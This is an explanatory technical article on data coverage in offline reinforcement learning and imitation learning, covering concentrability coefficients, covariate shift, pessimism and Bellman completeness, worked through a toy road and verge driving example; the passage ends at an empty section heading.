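# State coverage in offline reinforcement learning and imitation learning: why models trained on narrow expert data fail off the demonstrated path

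## Policies, recorded behaviour and the states it leaves out

Offline reinforcement learning and imitation learning are branches of machine learning that derive rules for acting from records of past behaviour, such as the log of a remotely operated robot arm or the steering of a human driver. In their basic forms, the learner fits a rule to a fixed dataset without trying anything out first. This makes the methods attractive where trial and error would be slow or dangerous, but it also means that the learner has examples only from the situations that the people recorded got into. Skilled people are good at avoiding trouble, so a record of expert behaviour holds many examples from a narrow range of situations and almost none from elsewhere. A rule fitted to that record can be useless just outside this range, even if it is excellent within it.

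Coverage is the share of the states a policy will encounter in use that appear in its training data. It matters for robots and simulated control problems, and it may also matter for sequence models, including language models, when they are trained on transcripts of skilled play or efficient routes.

### States, actions and policies

Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process. At each step, a decision-maker picks an action in the current state of its surroundings, which leads to a numerical reward and a new state. The state describes the present fully enough that knowing the earlier history would not improve a prediction of what comes next. The change from one state to the next is called a transition, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

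Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives an example in which an agent moves between two states, firm ground and sand. An attempt to move from firm ground to sand succeeds with probability 0.8, and an attempt to move back succeeds with probability 0.6. The agent is rewarded only for staying in the sand, where there is food. Real robots rarely observe the full state as this agent does. A single camera frame doesn't show how fast the car behind is approaching. Santana treats the observation as the state, perhaps with a few recent observations added, and accepts some loss of performance.

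A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Running a policy for H steps produces an episode, where H is the horizon and the sum of the rewards is the return. Some authors prefer a process that never ends, in which a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, for some discount factor γ below 1. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define both forms and call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon because it sets the time scale over which later rewards still matter.

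Policies differ in where they lead. The occupancy of a policy is the share of time it spends in each state. Over H steps this is

d(s) = (1/H) × [P(s₁ = s) + P(s₂ = s) + … + P(s_H = s)],

where each term is the probability that the policy is in state s at that step. The same definition appears in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) as a sampling procedure: run the policy, pick one of the time steps at random, and write down the state found there. Multiplying d(s) by the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s gives the occupancy of the state-action pair. Occupancy belongs to a policy and a world together. One and the same steering rule has a different occupancy on dry tarmac than on ice.

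The policy that produced a dataset is its behaviour policy, which need not be learned. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) mentions data from human demonstrators and conventional controllers. Whether the dataset covers another policy depends on how its distribution compares with the one that policy would produce. The usual measure of coverage is the concentrability coefficient, a ratio between the two distributions.

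### Four tasks for one record

A car's driving log might record, for every step, the state, the steering command, the next state and perhaps a reward. A model can learn at least four different things from such a log, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them.

Offline reinforcement learning looks for a high-reward policy using a fixed dataset and no further interaction. Chen and colleagues describe the data as a static set of samples from one or more behaviour policies, which may be unknown. The learner does not aim to imitate these policies, which may be mediocre, and can hope to outperform them by joining good parts of different episodes. It needs some information about reward, though not necessarily at every step. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies data that records only the outcome of each whole episode,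 without rewards for individual steps.

Behavioural cloning ignores reward and fits a policy by ordinary supervised learning, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct label. When the set of actions is finite, the usual loss for one example is −ln π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to the expert's action. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and about 0.69 if it is 0.5. For continuous actions such as steering angles, the squared distance between the predicted action and the expert's serves as the loss. As Santana points out, the likelihood calculation treats state-action pairs as independent, although consecutive moments of one drive clearly are not. Cloning also assumes that the expert is competent, because the loss does not distinguish good actions from bad ones.

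Fitting a dynamics model means learning to predict the next state from the present state and action. In a small world, this can be done by counting. In Santana's example, the estimate of the 0.8 probability is the fraction of recorded attempts to move off the firm ground that ended in the sand. If the log has no such attempts, the probability can't be estimated this way. The model is often used for planning, where the learner computes the best policy as though the estimated dynamics were exact. A dynamics model learned from rich observations such as video is often called a world model, though that term can also mean the representation of a world inside a sequence model.

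Next-token prediction treats the log as a string of symbols, called tokens. A sequence model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to each possible next one, and its loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Formally, this is very close to behavioural cloning with a finite list of actions. What the model learns depends on what the string contains. If the string contains only actions, such as the moves of a board game, the model clones the player using the history of moves in place of the state, and the board position may never appear in the string. If states and actions alternate, the same loss fits a policy where the next token is part of an action and a dynamics model where it is part of a state.

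### When outputs choose later inputs

When a program misreads one X-ray, the error does not affect the next X-ray it sees. If it errs on one image in a hundred in a fair test, it will err on about one in a hundred in the clinic, provided that the clinic's images resemble the test images. Ordinary supervised learning relies on that condition. A program that drives a car violates it because its actions affect its later inputs. If it steers slightly too far left, the next camera frame is taken from slightly too far left, and the expert's record may contain few or no frames like it. The learner is therefore trained on inputs that follow the expert's occupancy but used on inputs that follow its own.

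Covariate shift is a difference between the states in the training data and the states met in use, while the correct action in each state stays the same. (A covariate is an input variable, here the state.) In behavioural cloning, the shift can reinforce itself. Gammelli and colleagues describe how small prediction errors carry the learner into states that the demonstrations rarely or never contain, where it makes worse decisions that carry it further away. The first deviation can occur without a large mistake, and Santana lists many sources for it, including a network too small to match the expert, too few demonstrations, sensor noise, control delays and chance in the environment.

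A low error on held-out demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that a cloned policy will work. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, draws this conclusion and says that success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that arise in execution. Still, policies trained on human demonstrations have solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison could not, and the survey advises checking data coverage, training choices and distribution shift before blaming a failure on supervised learning itself. Fresh observations at every step also help, because they let a robot detect drift and respond, but *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that this feedback does not ensure that the demonstrations cover every unfamiliar situation.

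Pomerleau had recognised the problem by the late 1980s. *ALVINN* described a neural network that was trained on simulated road images and steered a converted van, and warned that a network trained on human driving would also need to see how to recover from a mistake. In his follow-up, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau did train on a human driver, and explained that a person who keeps to the centre of the road never shows the network a misaligned car. He shifted and rotated each camera image in software to make 14 more in which the van appeared out of position, and altered the steering direction to match.

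Offline reinforcement learning has the same mismatch for a different reason. A cloned policy departs from the data by accident, but a learner must choose different actions to improve on the behaviour policy, since the same actions would yield the same return. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, reports that most of the literature on offline reinforcement learning deals with this problem, in which the policy becomes unreliable once it leads outside the states and actions in the dataset. Planning with a dynamics model has a similar effect, because the planner uses the model to evaluate whichever actions look promising, whether or not they were recorded.

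In all these cases the world stays the same and the learner's choices produce the shift. A change in the world, such as a road that has iced over since the recording, is a separate problem. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies this problem, letting the dynamics at test time differ arbitrarily from those in training and allowing the policy to abstain.

### Off the data manifold

The network in Pomerleau's follow-up took in an image of 960 brightness values. Almost all combinations of these values look like static. Those that look like a road seen from the middle of the lane form something like a thin, curved sheet in the space of all possible images. Mathematicians call a smooth sheet like this a manifold. A state is off the data manifold when it is unlike any state in the training data, so the data doesn't constrain the model's output there.

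The model is a formula that accepts any 960 numbers, so it still produces a steering command even if the input is static instead of a road. That command depends on the network's design, its random starting weights and how the function fitted to the recorded images extends to images unlike them. Two networks with identical errors on the recorded data can give opposite commands for such an image.

A policy does not necessarily fail in a state that is missing from its training data. Pomerleau found that his network could drive along parts of the road it had never encountered, which is unsurprising if a new stretch of road, seen from the middle of the lane, looks much like the old ones. This kind of generalisation is the reason for using neural networks. It has limits, but we cannot tell where they are from the recorded data alone.

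### A car on the road or on the verge

A toy world with two states makes the problem precise. A car is either on the road or on the verge. Each episode starts on the road and lasts H steps. On the road, the car can steer correctly, which keeps it on the road, or incorrectly, which puts it on the verge at the next step. The verge has only one action. In the returning version, this action brings the car back to the road; in the staying version, it keeps the car on the verge until the episode ends. Each step that begins on the road earns a reward of 1, and each step that begins on the verge earns 0.

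Suppose that H is 10 and that a driver steers wrongly once, at the third step. In the returning version, the car is on the verge only at step four, which is one tenth of the time, and the return is 9. In the staying version, it is on the verge from step four to step ten, which is seven tenths of the time, and the return is 3. The driver has no choices to make on the verge, so the difference in return comes entirely from whether the environment puts the car back on the road after the one wrong decision.

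A perfect expert always chooses the right steering action, so its occupancy is 1 on the road and 0 on the verge. Its record is the same in both versions of the world: road, right, road, right, with a reward of 1 each time. A million more episodes would be copies of the first, so no method could use them to work out which version they came from.

This gap affects each of the four tasks differently. In behavioural cloning, every example contains the right action, and a clone that always copies it never reaches the verge. A clone that leaves even a little probability on the wrong action will sometimes reach a state that is missing from the record. An offline reinforcement learner can learn the reward for steering rightly, but it has no evidence on whether steering wrongly would lose the reward of one step or of all the remaining steps. A dynamics model has three transitions to learn and data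 on only one. A model that predicts "road" for every state and action fits the record perfectly, but it is wrong about steering wrongly in both versions and about the verge in the staying version. In next-token prediction, a model that only alternates the words "road" and "right" reaches zero loss on this record and any other from the same expert, and that loss doesn't measure what the model would output after the word "verge".

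## How coverage is measured

To measure coverage, we compare two distributions over state-action pairs. One is the occupancy d^π(s, a) of the policy π that we want to use or evaluate. The other is the data distribution μ(s, a), the probability that a step drawn at random from the recording process has state s and action a. The concentrability coefficient of the policy is the largest ratio between them:

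C = sup d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a).

The supremum (sup) is taken over all state-action pairs, and it is the maximum when there are finitely many. If C is 4, no pair is more than four times as common under the policy as in the data. Both distributions sum to 1, so C is never below 1, and it equals 1 only if they are identical. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) counts 0/0 as 0 and a positive number divided by 0 as infinity. A pair that the policy never visits can therefore be missing from the data without affecting C, but C is infinite if even one pair that the policy visits is missing.

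### A driver who sometimes errs

In the returning version of the road example, each wrong turn of the wheel puts the car on the verge for one step. Suppose the recorded driver now errs on 5% of the steps that begin on the road. Over a long drive, there are 0.05 verge steps for every road step, so verge steps make up 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%, of the record. A learner that errs on 20% of road steps spends 0.2/1.2, or 16.7%, of its time on the verge. The ratio of the learner's share to the record's is therefore 3.5. The ratio for steering wrongly on the road is also 3.5, because each wrong action leads to exactly one verge step. Steering correctly on the road takes up 66.7% of the learner's time and 90.5% of the record, a ratio of 0.74. C is the largest of these ratios, 3.5.

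The coefficient is useful because it limits how much worse a model can look when the policy changes. Let ξ(s, a) be the size of some error that a fitted model makes at each pair, such as its probability of predicting the wrong next state. Its average under the new policy is

Σ d^π(s, a) ξ(s, a) = Σ μ(s, a) × [d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a)] × ξ(s, a) ≤ C × Σ μ(s, a) ξ(s, a).

The equality comes from multiplying and dividing each term by μ. The ratio in brackets is an importance weight, which counts a recorded step more heavily if the new policy visits that pair more often than it appears in the data. No weight exceeds C and no error is negative, so replacing every weight with C cannot decrease the sum. This gives an upper bound of C times the average error on the data.

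Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of the driver's steps. If all its mistakes are on the verge, it is wrong on 21% of verge steps, and its error rate on the learner's steps is 3.5%, exactly C times as high. If all its mistakes concern correct steering on the road, the rate falls to 0.74%. The same argument applies to squared errors, so root-mean-square error grows by at most a factor of the square root of C, here 1.87.

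C compares occupancies rather than whole episodes, which matters because the ratio between an episode's probabilities under two policies can grow exponentially with the horizon. A ten-step episode in which the car leaves the road at every opportunity contains five errors, so it is 4^5 = 1,024 times as likely under the learner as under the driver. Methods that reweight complete episodes must handle such ratios, a problem Jiang and Xie call the curse of horizon. Occupancies avoid it because every history that ends on the verge counts as a visit to the same state.

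### One policy or all of them

Single-policy coverage requires a finite, preferably small, C for one policy, usually the best one. All-policy coverage requires it for every policy that the learner might choose. All-policy coverage implies single-policy coverage for each policy in the class, but the converse fails badly, as the road example shows for four different drivers:

| Driver's error rate on road steps | C for a perfect expert | C for a learner that errs on 20% of road steps | Largest C for any policy |
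|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.1% | 1.002 | 167 | 500.5 |
| 5% | 1.11 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| 33.3% | 2 | 1.33 | 2 |

The last-column figures for the two competent but imperfect drivers come from a policy that makes an error whenever one is possible and so spends half its time on the roadside verge.

As the driver improves, the record covers good driving better and everything else worse. With a perfect expert's record, C is 1 for the expert and infinite for any learner that ever errs. A cloned policy is rarely identical to the expert, so the expert's C of 1 gives it no guarantee.

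In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) place datasets on a scale using C*, the single-policy coverage coefficient of the optimal policy. Pure expert data have C* = 1, and a larger value means that the dataset also contains states or actions that the optimal policy visits less often or not at all. In the table, these extra samples reduce the learner's coefficient from infinity to 3.5, even though they seem useless for imitation.

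A learner can still succeed when C is infinite. In the returning version, a learner that errs on one road step in a thousand spends only 0.2% of its time on pairs missing from the perfect record, so even a model that is always wrong on those pairs can have only a limited effect on the average. The bound doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the ratio, not on how often the policy reaches those pairs. Continuous actions make the problem worse, since a tiny difference from the expert's steering angle can make the ratio infinite.

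All-policy coverage is also a demanding assumption about the environment, not just the data, because in some environments no dataset can provide it. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, define it using admissible distributions, which are the distributions over state-action pairs that some policy can produce at some time step. They consider a tree-shaped environment where every sequence of actions leads to a different leaf. With two actions and 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 leaves, and each has a policy that reaches it with certainty. No dataset can give every leaf more than about a millionth of its weight, so C is at least about a million.

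*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced coverability, the lowest value of C that any data distribution could achieve for a whole class of policies. It is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the largest occupancy that any policy in the class can give each pair. In the returning road world, coverability is 2, the sum of 1 for steering correctly, 1/2 for steering wrongly and 1/2 for the verge. Data from the driver who errs a third of the time achieves this value, so the data that best covers all policies includes frequent mistakes. Coverability can also be small in worlds with huge numbers of states. Chen and Jiang show that when images come from a few hidden situations, such as the cells of a grid, some data distribution keeps C at or below the number of hidden situations times the number of actions.

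### A condition on transitions

The coefficient originated in a mismatch between two ways of measuring error. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, studied an algorithm that repeatedly fits a function predicting how much reward can still be earned from each state. Most earlier analyses followed the largest error in any state, which does not grow as it passes through the dynamics. Regression on sampled states, however, controls only an average error, and an average can grow if the policy goes where samples were rare. In 2003 Munos had connected the two for finite worlds with a condition on single transitions:

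P(s′ | s, a) ≤ C_S × μ(s′) for all s, a and s′.

Munos and Szepesvári extended the analysis to infinite state spaces and finite samples. In their work, the user could choose μ, because it was the distribution used to sample states in a simulator rather than the distribution of logged data.

This condition is now called pushforward concentrability. It constrains the states that every policy reaches, even though its definition doesn't refer to a policy. The probability of arriving in s′ is an average of P(s′ | s, a) over the state-action pairs the policy could have been in one step before, so if none of those values exceeds C_S × μ(s′), their average can't either. Bounding the ratios for state-action pairs also requires data on every action. Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, therefore also require that each action have probability at least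 1/C_A in every state in the data, and that the starting states satisfy the same bound as the transitions. Every state-action ratio is then at most C_S × C_A at every step, so the conditions together imply all-policy coverage.

The pushforward condition is stricter than ordinary concentrability, and the bound it gives is often loose. For the driver who errs 5% of the time, a wrong action always leads to the verge, and the verge makes up 1/21 of the record, so C_S is 21. Wrong steering has probability 1/20 on the road, so C_A is 20. Their product is 420, but no policy produces a ratio above 21 at any single step. Li (2025) notes in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary concentrability can be arbitrarily smaller than the pushforward version.

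Noise in the dynamics helps the pushforward condition, because it spreads each transition over many next states. In a continuous space, a deterministic transition puts all its probability on one point, which a smooth data distribution can't match, and C_S is infinite. Munos and Szepesvári wanted to include such systems, so they also defined a weaker coefficient. Let c(m) be the largest ratio between the distribution of states after m steps, under any sequence of policies, and μ. Their discounted-average concentrability is

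(1 − γ)² × Σ m γ^(m−1) c(m), summed over m = 1, 2, 3, …

The weights add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the ratios at different depths. The ratio can grow with depth, provided it grows more slowly than discounting shrinks the weights. Because c(m) never exceeds C_S, the pushforward condition implies this one.

### Coverage of features

Density ratios do not account for similarity between states. By that measure, almost no dataset covers the states a camera-driven car encounters, since no two frames are exactly the same. Yet Pomerleau's network drove on new stretches of road that looked like those it was trained on. Feature coverage accounts for such generalisation by comparing the data and the policy through numerical features φ(s, a), assuming that the relevant errors are linear in those features.

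Take a single feature x, the car's distance in metres to the right of the centre line, with negative values to the left. Suppose that the record contains only positions 1 metre to either side and that the learner drives 2 metres from the centre. The density ratio is infinite. But if the model's error is proportional to x, its squared error at 2 metres is four times that at 1 metre, and the feature-based ratio is 4. With several features, the ratio is the largest value of

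E_π[(u·φ)²] / E_μ[(u·φ)²]

over all directions u, where E_π and E_μ are averages under the policy and the data. It stays finite as long as the data vary along every feature direction that the policy uses. The whole gain comes from the assumption of linearity. If the error bends upwards beyond 1 metre, the figure of 4 guarantees nothing.

*Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (2026) proves that a finite density ratio implies feature coverage of this kind, with a coefficient no larger than C. The car 2 metres from the centre shows that the converse is false. Some authors use the same name for a different condition, that the features in the data span the entire feature space, whatever the policy. Single-policy coverage does not imply this condition, because an expert's record covers the expert perfectly even if all its feature vectors point the same way. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to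 the theory of offline reinforcement learning, uses the spanning condition. It points out that spanning features and a function class containing the true function are enough to learn from a moderate amount of data in supervised learning, but not in offline reinforcement learning.

### Why the record does not reveal C

Computing C requires both distributions, and a dataset gives neither exactly. The policy's occupancy depends on the transition probabilities, including those for actions that nobody recorded. For example, the same driver errs on 5% of road steps and the same learner on 20%, in ten-step episodes that start on the road. C is 3.55 in the returning version and 2.80 in the staying version, although neither the driver nor the learner steers differently between versions. Jiang and Xie note that a problem with only one state is an exception, because the occupancy is then just the policy's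 action probabilities.

The data distribution is uncertain too, because the record is only a sample from it. A driver who errs on one road step in a thousand has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, and that error-free record would be identical to a perfect expert's. For the learner who errs on 20% of road steps, C is 167 if the imperfect driver produced the record and infinite if the expert did.

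C* is also difficult to measure because it depends on the optimal policy, which the learner is trying to find. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends estimating substitutes before deploying a policy, such as approximate density ratios or leverage scores. A leverage score measures how weakly the data constrain a prediction at a given feature vector. If coverage looks poor, Steier advises withholding the policy until more data are available. These checks can expose a gap, but in regions without data they depend on the chosen features or models being right.

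### Worst cases and averages

C takes its value from a single state-action pair. Imagine a pair that occupies 0.1% of the policy's time and a millionth of the data. Its ratio is 1,000, so C is at least 1,000 even if the two distributions agree almost everywhere else. A gentler measure averages the ratio over the policy's own visits:

Σ d^π(s, a) × [d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a)].

The rare pair contributes 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 to this sum, bringing it to about 2. Subtracting 1 from the sum gives the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The sum never exceeds C. For the driver with 5% errors and the learner with 20%, the sum is 1.66, while C is 3.5. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the learner's average error is therefore at most √1.66 = 1.29 times the root-mean-square error on the data, compared with 1.87 times when the bound uses C.

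Coverage can also be measured using only the errors that functions available to the learner can make. Many offline methods estimate the return that will follow each action. This estimate should equal the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step, and the difference is the Bellman error. Jiang and Xie compare each function's mean squared Bellman error under the policy with the same error on the data, and take the largest ratio over all functions the learner could fit. A state-action pair with a very large density ratio does not make the error ratio large if no function in the class can be badly wrong there while fitting the data well. For linear functions that satisfy a further condition on the class, the features again limit the error ratio.

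A still smaller coefficient allows errors of opposite sign to cancel. Its numerator is the square of the policy's average Bellman error, rather than the average of the squared errors. If the car spends equal time 2 metres to the left and 2 metres to the right of the centre, and the Bellman error is proportional to x, the ratio is 4 when the errors are squared before averaging and 0 when they are averaged first. In the linear case, the data need only cover the policy's mean feature vector, and *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) calls this the tightest coverage measure known for estimating a policy's return. However, cancellation can make the estimate of the total return accurate while leaving the values of individual states wrong. Robust and Bayesian versions also exist for learned dynamics models, and *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning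 Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) bounds them by the density ratio.

Averaging alone does not make the measure finite for the perfect expert's record. The chi-squared version is still infinite for a learner that errs once in a million steps, because it also divides by zero at the verge. The Bellman-error ratios are infinite if the function class allows any value there, since a function can then fit every recorded step and be wrong only on the verge. They become finite only if the class links values on the verge to values on the road, and the expert's record cannot be used to check whether that link is correct.

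## What coverage guarantees for offline reinforcement learning

To improve on recorded behaviour, a learner has to compare actions by the rewards they lead to. Most methods do this by estimating Q*(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The central algorithm in the theory is fitted Q-iteration. Chen and Jiang describe a deep Q-network trained on logged data as an approximate version of this algorithm.

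The algorithm needs a list of recorded steps (s, a, r, s′), each giving a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and a class of functions to choose from. It starts with an arbitrary function f₀ from the class. Round k then has two parts:

1. For each recorded step, compute the target r + γ max f_{k−1}(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′.
2. Choose the function f_k in the class whose values f_k(s, a) are closest to these targets in squared error.

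After the last round, the learned policy takes the action with the highest value in each state.

The regression in part 2 uses only recorded state-action pairs, but the maximum in part 1 ranges over every action available in s′, including actions that nobody took there. If the estimate for an unrecorded action is too low, it usually isn't the maximum and so doesn't affect the target. But if it is too high, it enters the target, and the next regression fits it as though it were correct.

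Suppose the drive in the road example never ends and the discount factor is 0.9. Steering correctly is worth 10. Steering wrongly once and driving perfectly afterwards is worth 9.1 in the returning version and 1 in the staying version. In a perfect expert's record, every step is (road, right, 1, road). Suppose also that the function is a table with one entry per state-action pair, and that the entry for steering wrongly starts at 20. The first target for steering correctly is 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, and every later target is the same because no recorded step changes the entry for steering wrongly. The learner therefore leaves the road at every opportunity. If all entries had started at 0, the value of steering correctly would have climbed to 10, and the learner would have driven perfectly after training on the same record.

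Neural networks add a feedback loop, since fitting the recorded actions also changes the estimates for unrecorded ones. Suppose the fitted function always assigns wrong steering 1.2 times the value of correct steering. Each round then sets the value of correct steering to 1 plus 1.08 times its previous value. Starting from 0, this value reaches 14.5 after ten rounds and grows without limit, even though every regression fits its targets perfectly.

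### Bellman completeness

With unlimited data, the best possible answer to the regression in round k is the Bellman update of the previous function,

(Tf)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[max f(s′, a′)],

where R is the expected reward and E averages over next states. Realizability, the assumption that the class contains Q*, ensures that the correct final answer is available. It does not ensure that the intermediate answers are. Bellman completeness does, because it requires Tf to be in the class for every f in the class.

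As Chen and Jiang point out, enlarging the class can break completeness, though never realizability, so a bigger network is not automatically safer. A class containing only Q* is complete, because Q* is its own Bellman update. Adding the function that is 0 everywhere breaks completeness, because that function's update is the immediate reward, which is 1 on the road and 0 on the verge, and neither function in the class has those values.

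A learner could skip the rounds and search directly for a function that matches its own targets. When transitions are random, this search penalises functions whose value varies between possible next states, even if they are correct. Chen and Jiang show that the learner can estimate this penalty with a second regression and subtract it, but the class used for that regression must contain Tf, so the method still needs completeness.

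Completeness and all-policy coverage are together sufficient. Munos and Szepesvári had proved a guarantee of this kind for fitted value iteration in 2008, and Chen and Jiang give a simplified version for fitted Q-iteration. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy falls short of the optimal return by at most a fraction ε of the largest possible return, provided that the number of recorded steps is of the order

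C × ln(|F|/δ) / (ε² (1 − γ)⁴),

where |F| is the number of functions in the class. The number of states does not appear, so the result can apply to huge state spaces. The horizon is expensive, since raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the requirement by 10,000.

Here C has to cover every policy, because nobody knows in advance which policies will score highest under the intermediate functions. As a result, the formula oddly requires about 48 times as much data from the driver who errs on 0.1% of road steps as from the one who errs on 5%.

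### Pessimism

Actions that appear only rarely in the data can still mislead a learner. Rashidinejad and colleagues illustrate this with a single state in which the best action always pays 1/2 and every other action pays 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. If the data contains ten of the inferior actions once each, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them paid 1. If one did, a learner that picks the action with the highest average reward will choose an inferior action. They prove that for every dataset size of 500 or more steps, there is a problem in which this rule loses almost 0.3 on average, even though the best action makes up about 91% of the data.

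Their remedy is to rank actions by a lower confidence bound, which is the average reward minus a penalty for having little data. For an action tried N(a) times, out of A actions in total, the penalty is

b(a) = √(ln(2A/δ) / (2N(a))).

Suppose the data contain 990 trials of the best action and one trial of each of the ten others, and δ is 1/1,000. The penalty is 0.07 for the best action and 2.24 for each of the others. The best action then scores 0.43, while an action that gave a reward of 1 on its only trial scores −1.24.

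In problems with many steps, the algorithm subtracts the penalty in every update, so caution about a poorly recorded state also lowers the value of the actions that lead there. To see why this removes the need to cover bad policies, write J(π) for the true return of a policy, Ĵ(π) for its cautious estimate and π̂ for the policy with the highest estimate. For any other policy π,

J(π) − J(π̂) = [J(π) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

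The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest estimate. The last bracket is the amount by which the learner overestimates π̂. Without pessimism, it can be large for any policy the record covers badly, and choosing the policy with the highest estimate tends to favor those policies. When the estimate is a true lower bound, this bracket can't be positive either. That leaves only the first bracket, which depends on how well the record covers π. Rashidinejad and colleagues bound it by twice the penalties π would encounter, plus a small term for stopping after finitely many updates. A bad policy's estimate may be far too low, but this does no harm because that policy shouldn't be chosen anyway.

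Single-policy coverage is therefore enough in a world with a finite table of states and actions. With S states and N recorded steps, the loss is at most of the order

√(S C* / ((1 − γ)⁵ N)).

If the record from the perfect driver, whose C* is 1, is long enough, the penalty pushes the value of wrong steering below zero and the learner stays on the road. The learner does not have to determine whether the world is the returning or the staying version.

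Imitation can still do better than the lower confidence bound when the data are nearly expert. In the single-state problem, choosing the most frequent action has a loss that shrinks exponentially with N if the best action makes up more than half of the data, but it can fail completely if the share is less than half. The lower confidence bound has a loss of order 1/√N even in that second case. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no setting of the penalty is optimal in both cases. In the many-step problem, their bound on the loss improves from 1/√N to 1/N when C* is within about 1/N of 1.

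Large state spaces require function classes instead of tables. Jin, Yang and Wang proved in 2021 that pessimism with single-policy coverage works in linear Markov decision processes. *A Tutorial* defines these as processes whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, credit Xie and colleagues (2021) with the corresponding result for more general classes. That result assumes completeness and a function class that contains the value function of every policy, not just Q*. The learner rates each policy by the lowest return consistent with the data and picks the policy with the highest rating.

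### When coverage is not enough

In 2019, Chen and Jiang conjectured that all-policy coverage and realizability are not enough for sample-efficient offline reinforcement learning without a further condition such as completeness. Foster, Krishnamurthy, Simchi-Levi and Xu proved this in 2021. Their counterexample holds even if the function class contains the value function of every policy.

*A Tutorial* lists a 2024 result by Tkachuk and colleagues that the same conditions are sufficient for linear classes if the data consists of whole episodes produced by a policy. The 2021 counterexample applies to data made up of isolated steps, which do not show how the recorded policy reached each state.

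This left open whether completeness could make up for weaker coverage when the class is only known to contain Q*. Liu and colleagues proved in February 2026 that it can't. The main results for general function classes are now as follows:

| The function class | Coverage | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Contains Q* | Pushforward | Yes |
| Contains every policy's values | All policies | No |
| Contains Q* and is complete | All policies | Yes |
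| Contains every policy's values and is complete | The optimal policy | Yes |
| Contains Q* and is complete | The optimal policy | No |

In the construction behind the last row, each episode has three stages. In the first, the learner chooses between actions u and v. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and leads to a random state in group A. The other gives a reward of 1 with the slightly higher probability 1/2 + Δ and leads to a random state in group B. The second stage has only one action, which gives no reward and leads from any state in group A to s_A and from any state in group B to s_B.

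In the last stage, the learner chooses between x, y and z. In s_A, one of x and y gives a reward of 1, the other gives −2, and z gives 0. In s_B, z is the best action, with a reward of 1. The action that gives −2 in s_A also gives −2 in s_B, and the remaining action gives 0. The learner does not know which first action leads to group B, which middle states belong to which group, or which of x and y gives −2.

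The best policy takes the higher-reward first action, reaches s_B and chooses z, for an expected return of 3/2 + Δ. The dataset contains u and v equally often, all middle states equally often, and only z in the last stage. Every state-action pair that the best policy visits appears half as often in the dataset as under that policy, so its C is 2.

A class of four functions is enough to satisfy the other assumptions. An optimal player can earn 1 from both s_A and s_B, so Q* is 1 in every middle state. The four functions differ only in which first-stage action is worth 3/2 + Δ rather than 3/2, and in whether x or y is the costly action in the last stage. The class is also complete, because updating either version of the last stage gives 1 in every middle state, and updating the middle stage gives 1 plus the first reward, which is one of the two versions of the first stage.

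The Q* value of the wrong first action is only Δ lower than that of the right one, because an optimal player would also earn 1 in s_A. The learner can't earn that 1 reliably because it has to guess between x and y, which loses 1/2 on average. Its best option in s_A is therefore z, which gives a reward of 0, so the wrong first action reduces its total reward by 1 + Δ. In ordinary problems, confusing two actions whose values differ by Δ reduces the total reward by only Δ.

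The record offers two ways to find the right first action. The learner can compare the average rewards of u and v, but telling 1/2 from 1/2 + Δ takes about 1/Δ² samples. Or it can trace where the actions lead, by finding a middle state that appears both in a step from the first stage and in a step to the last. With |S| states, such a coincidence is unlikely before about √|S| samples, for the same reason that it takes only 23 people to make a shared birthday likely. To bring the expected loss down to ε, any algorithm needs at least of the order of

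(1/ε) × min(√|S|, 1/Δ²)

samples. With a trillion states and Δ = 0.001, both terms in the minimum are a million. The designer of the problem can increase both without changing C or adding a fifth function.

A function class containing every policy's value function would help the learner more. The policy that always ends with z earns 0 after group A and 1 after group B, so its value function separates the two groups, which Q* does not. The learner could also solve this small version with data from whole episodes, because a single episode shows which first action led to s_B. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the construction to longer episodes. The lower bound for whole episodes is the smallest of 2^H, √|S| and 1/Δ², divided by ε and a polynomial in H.

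### What restores learning

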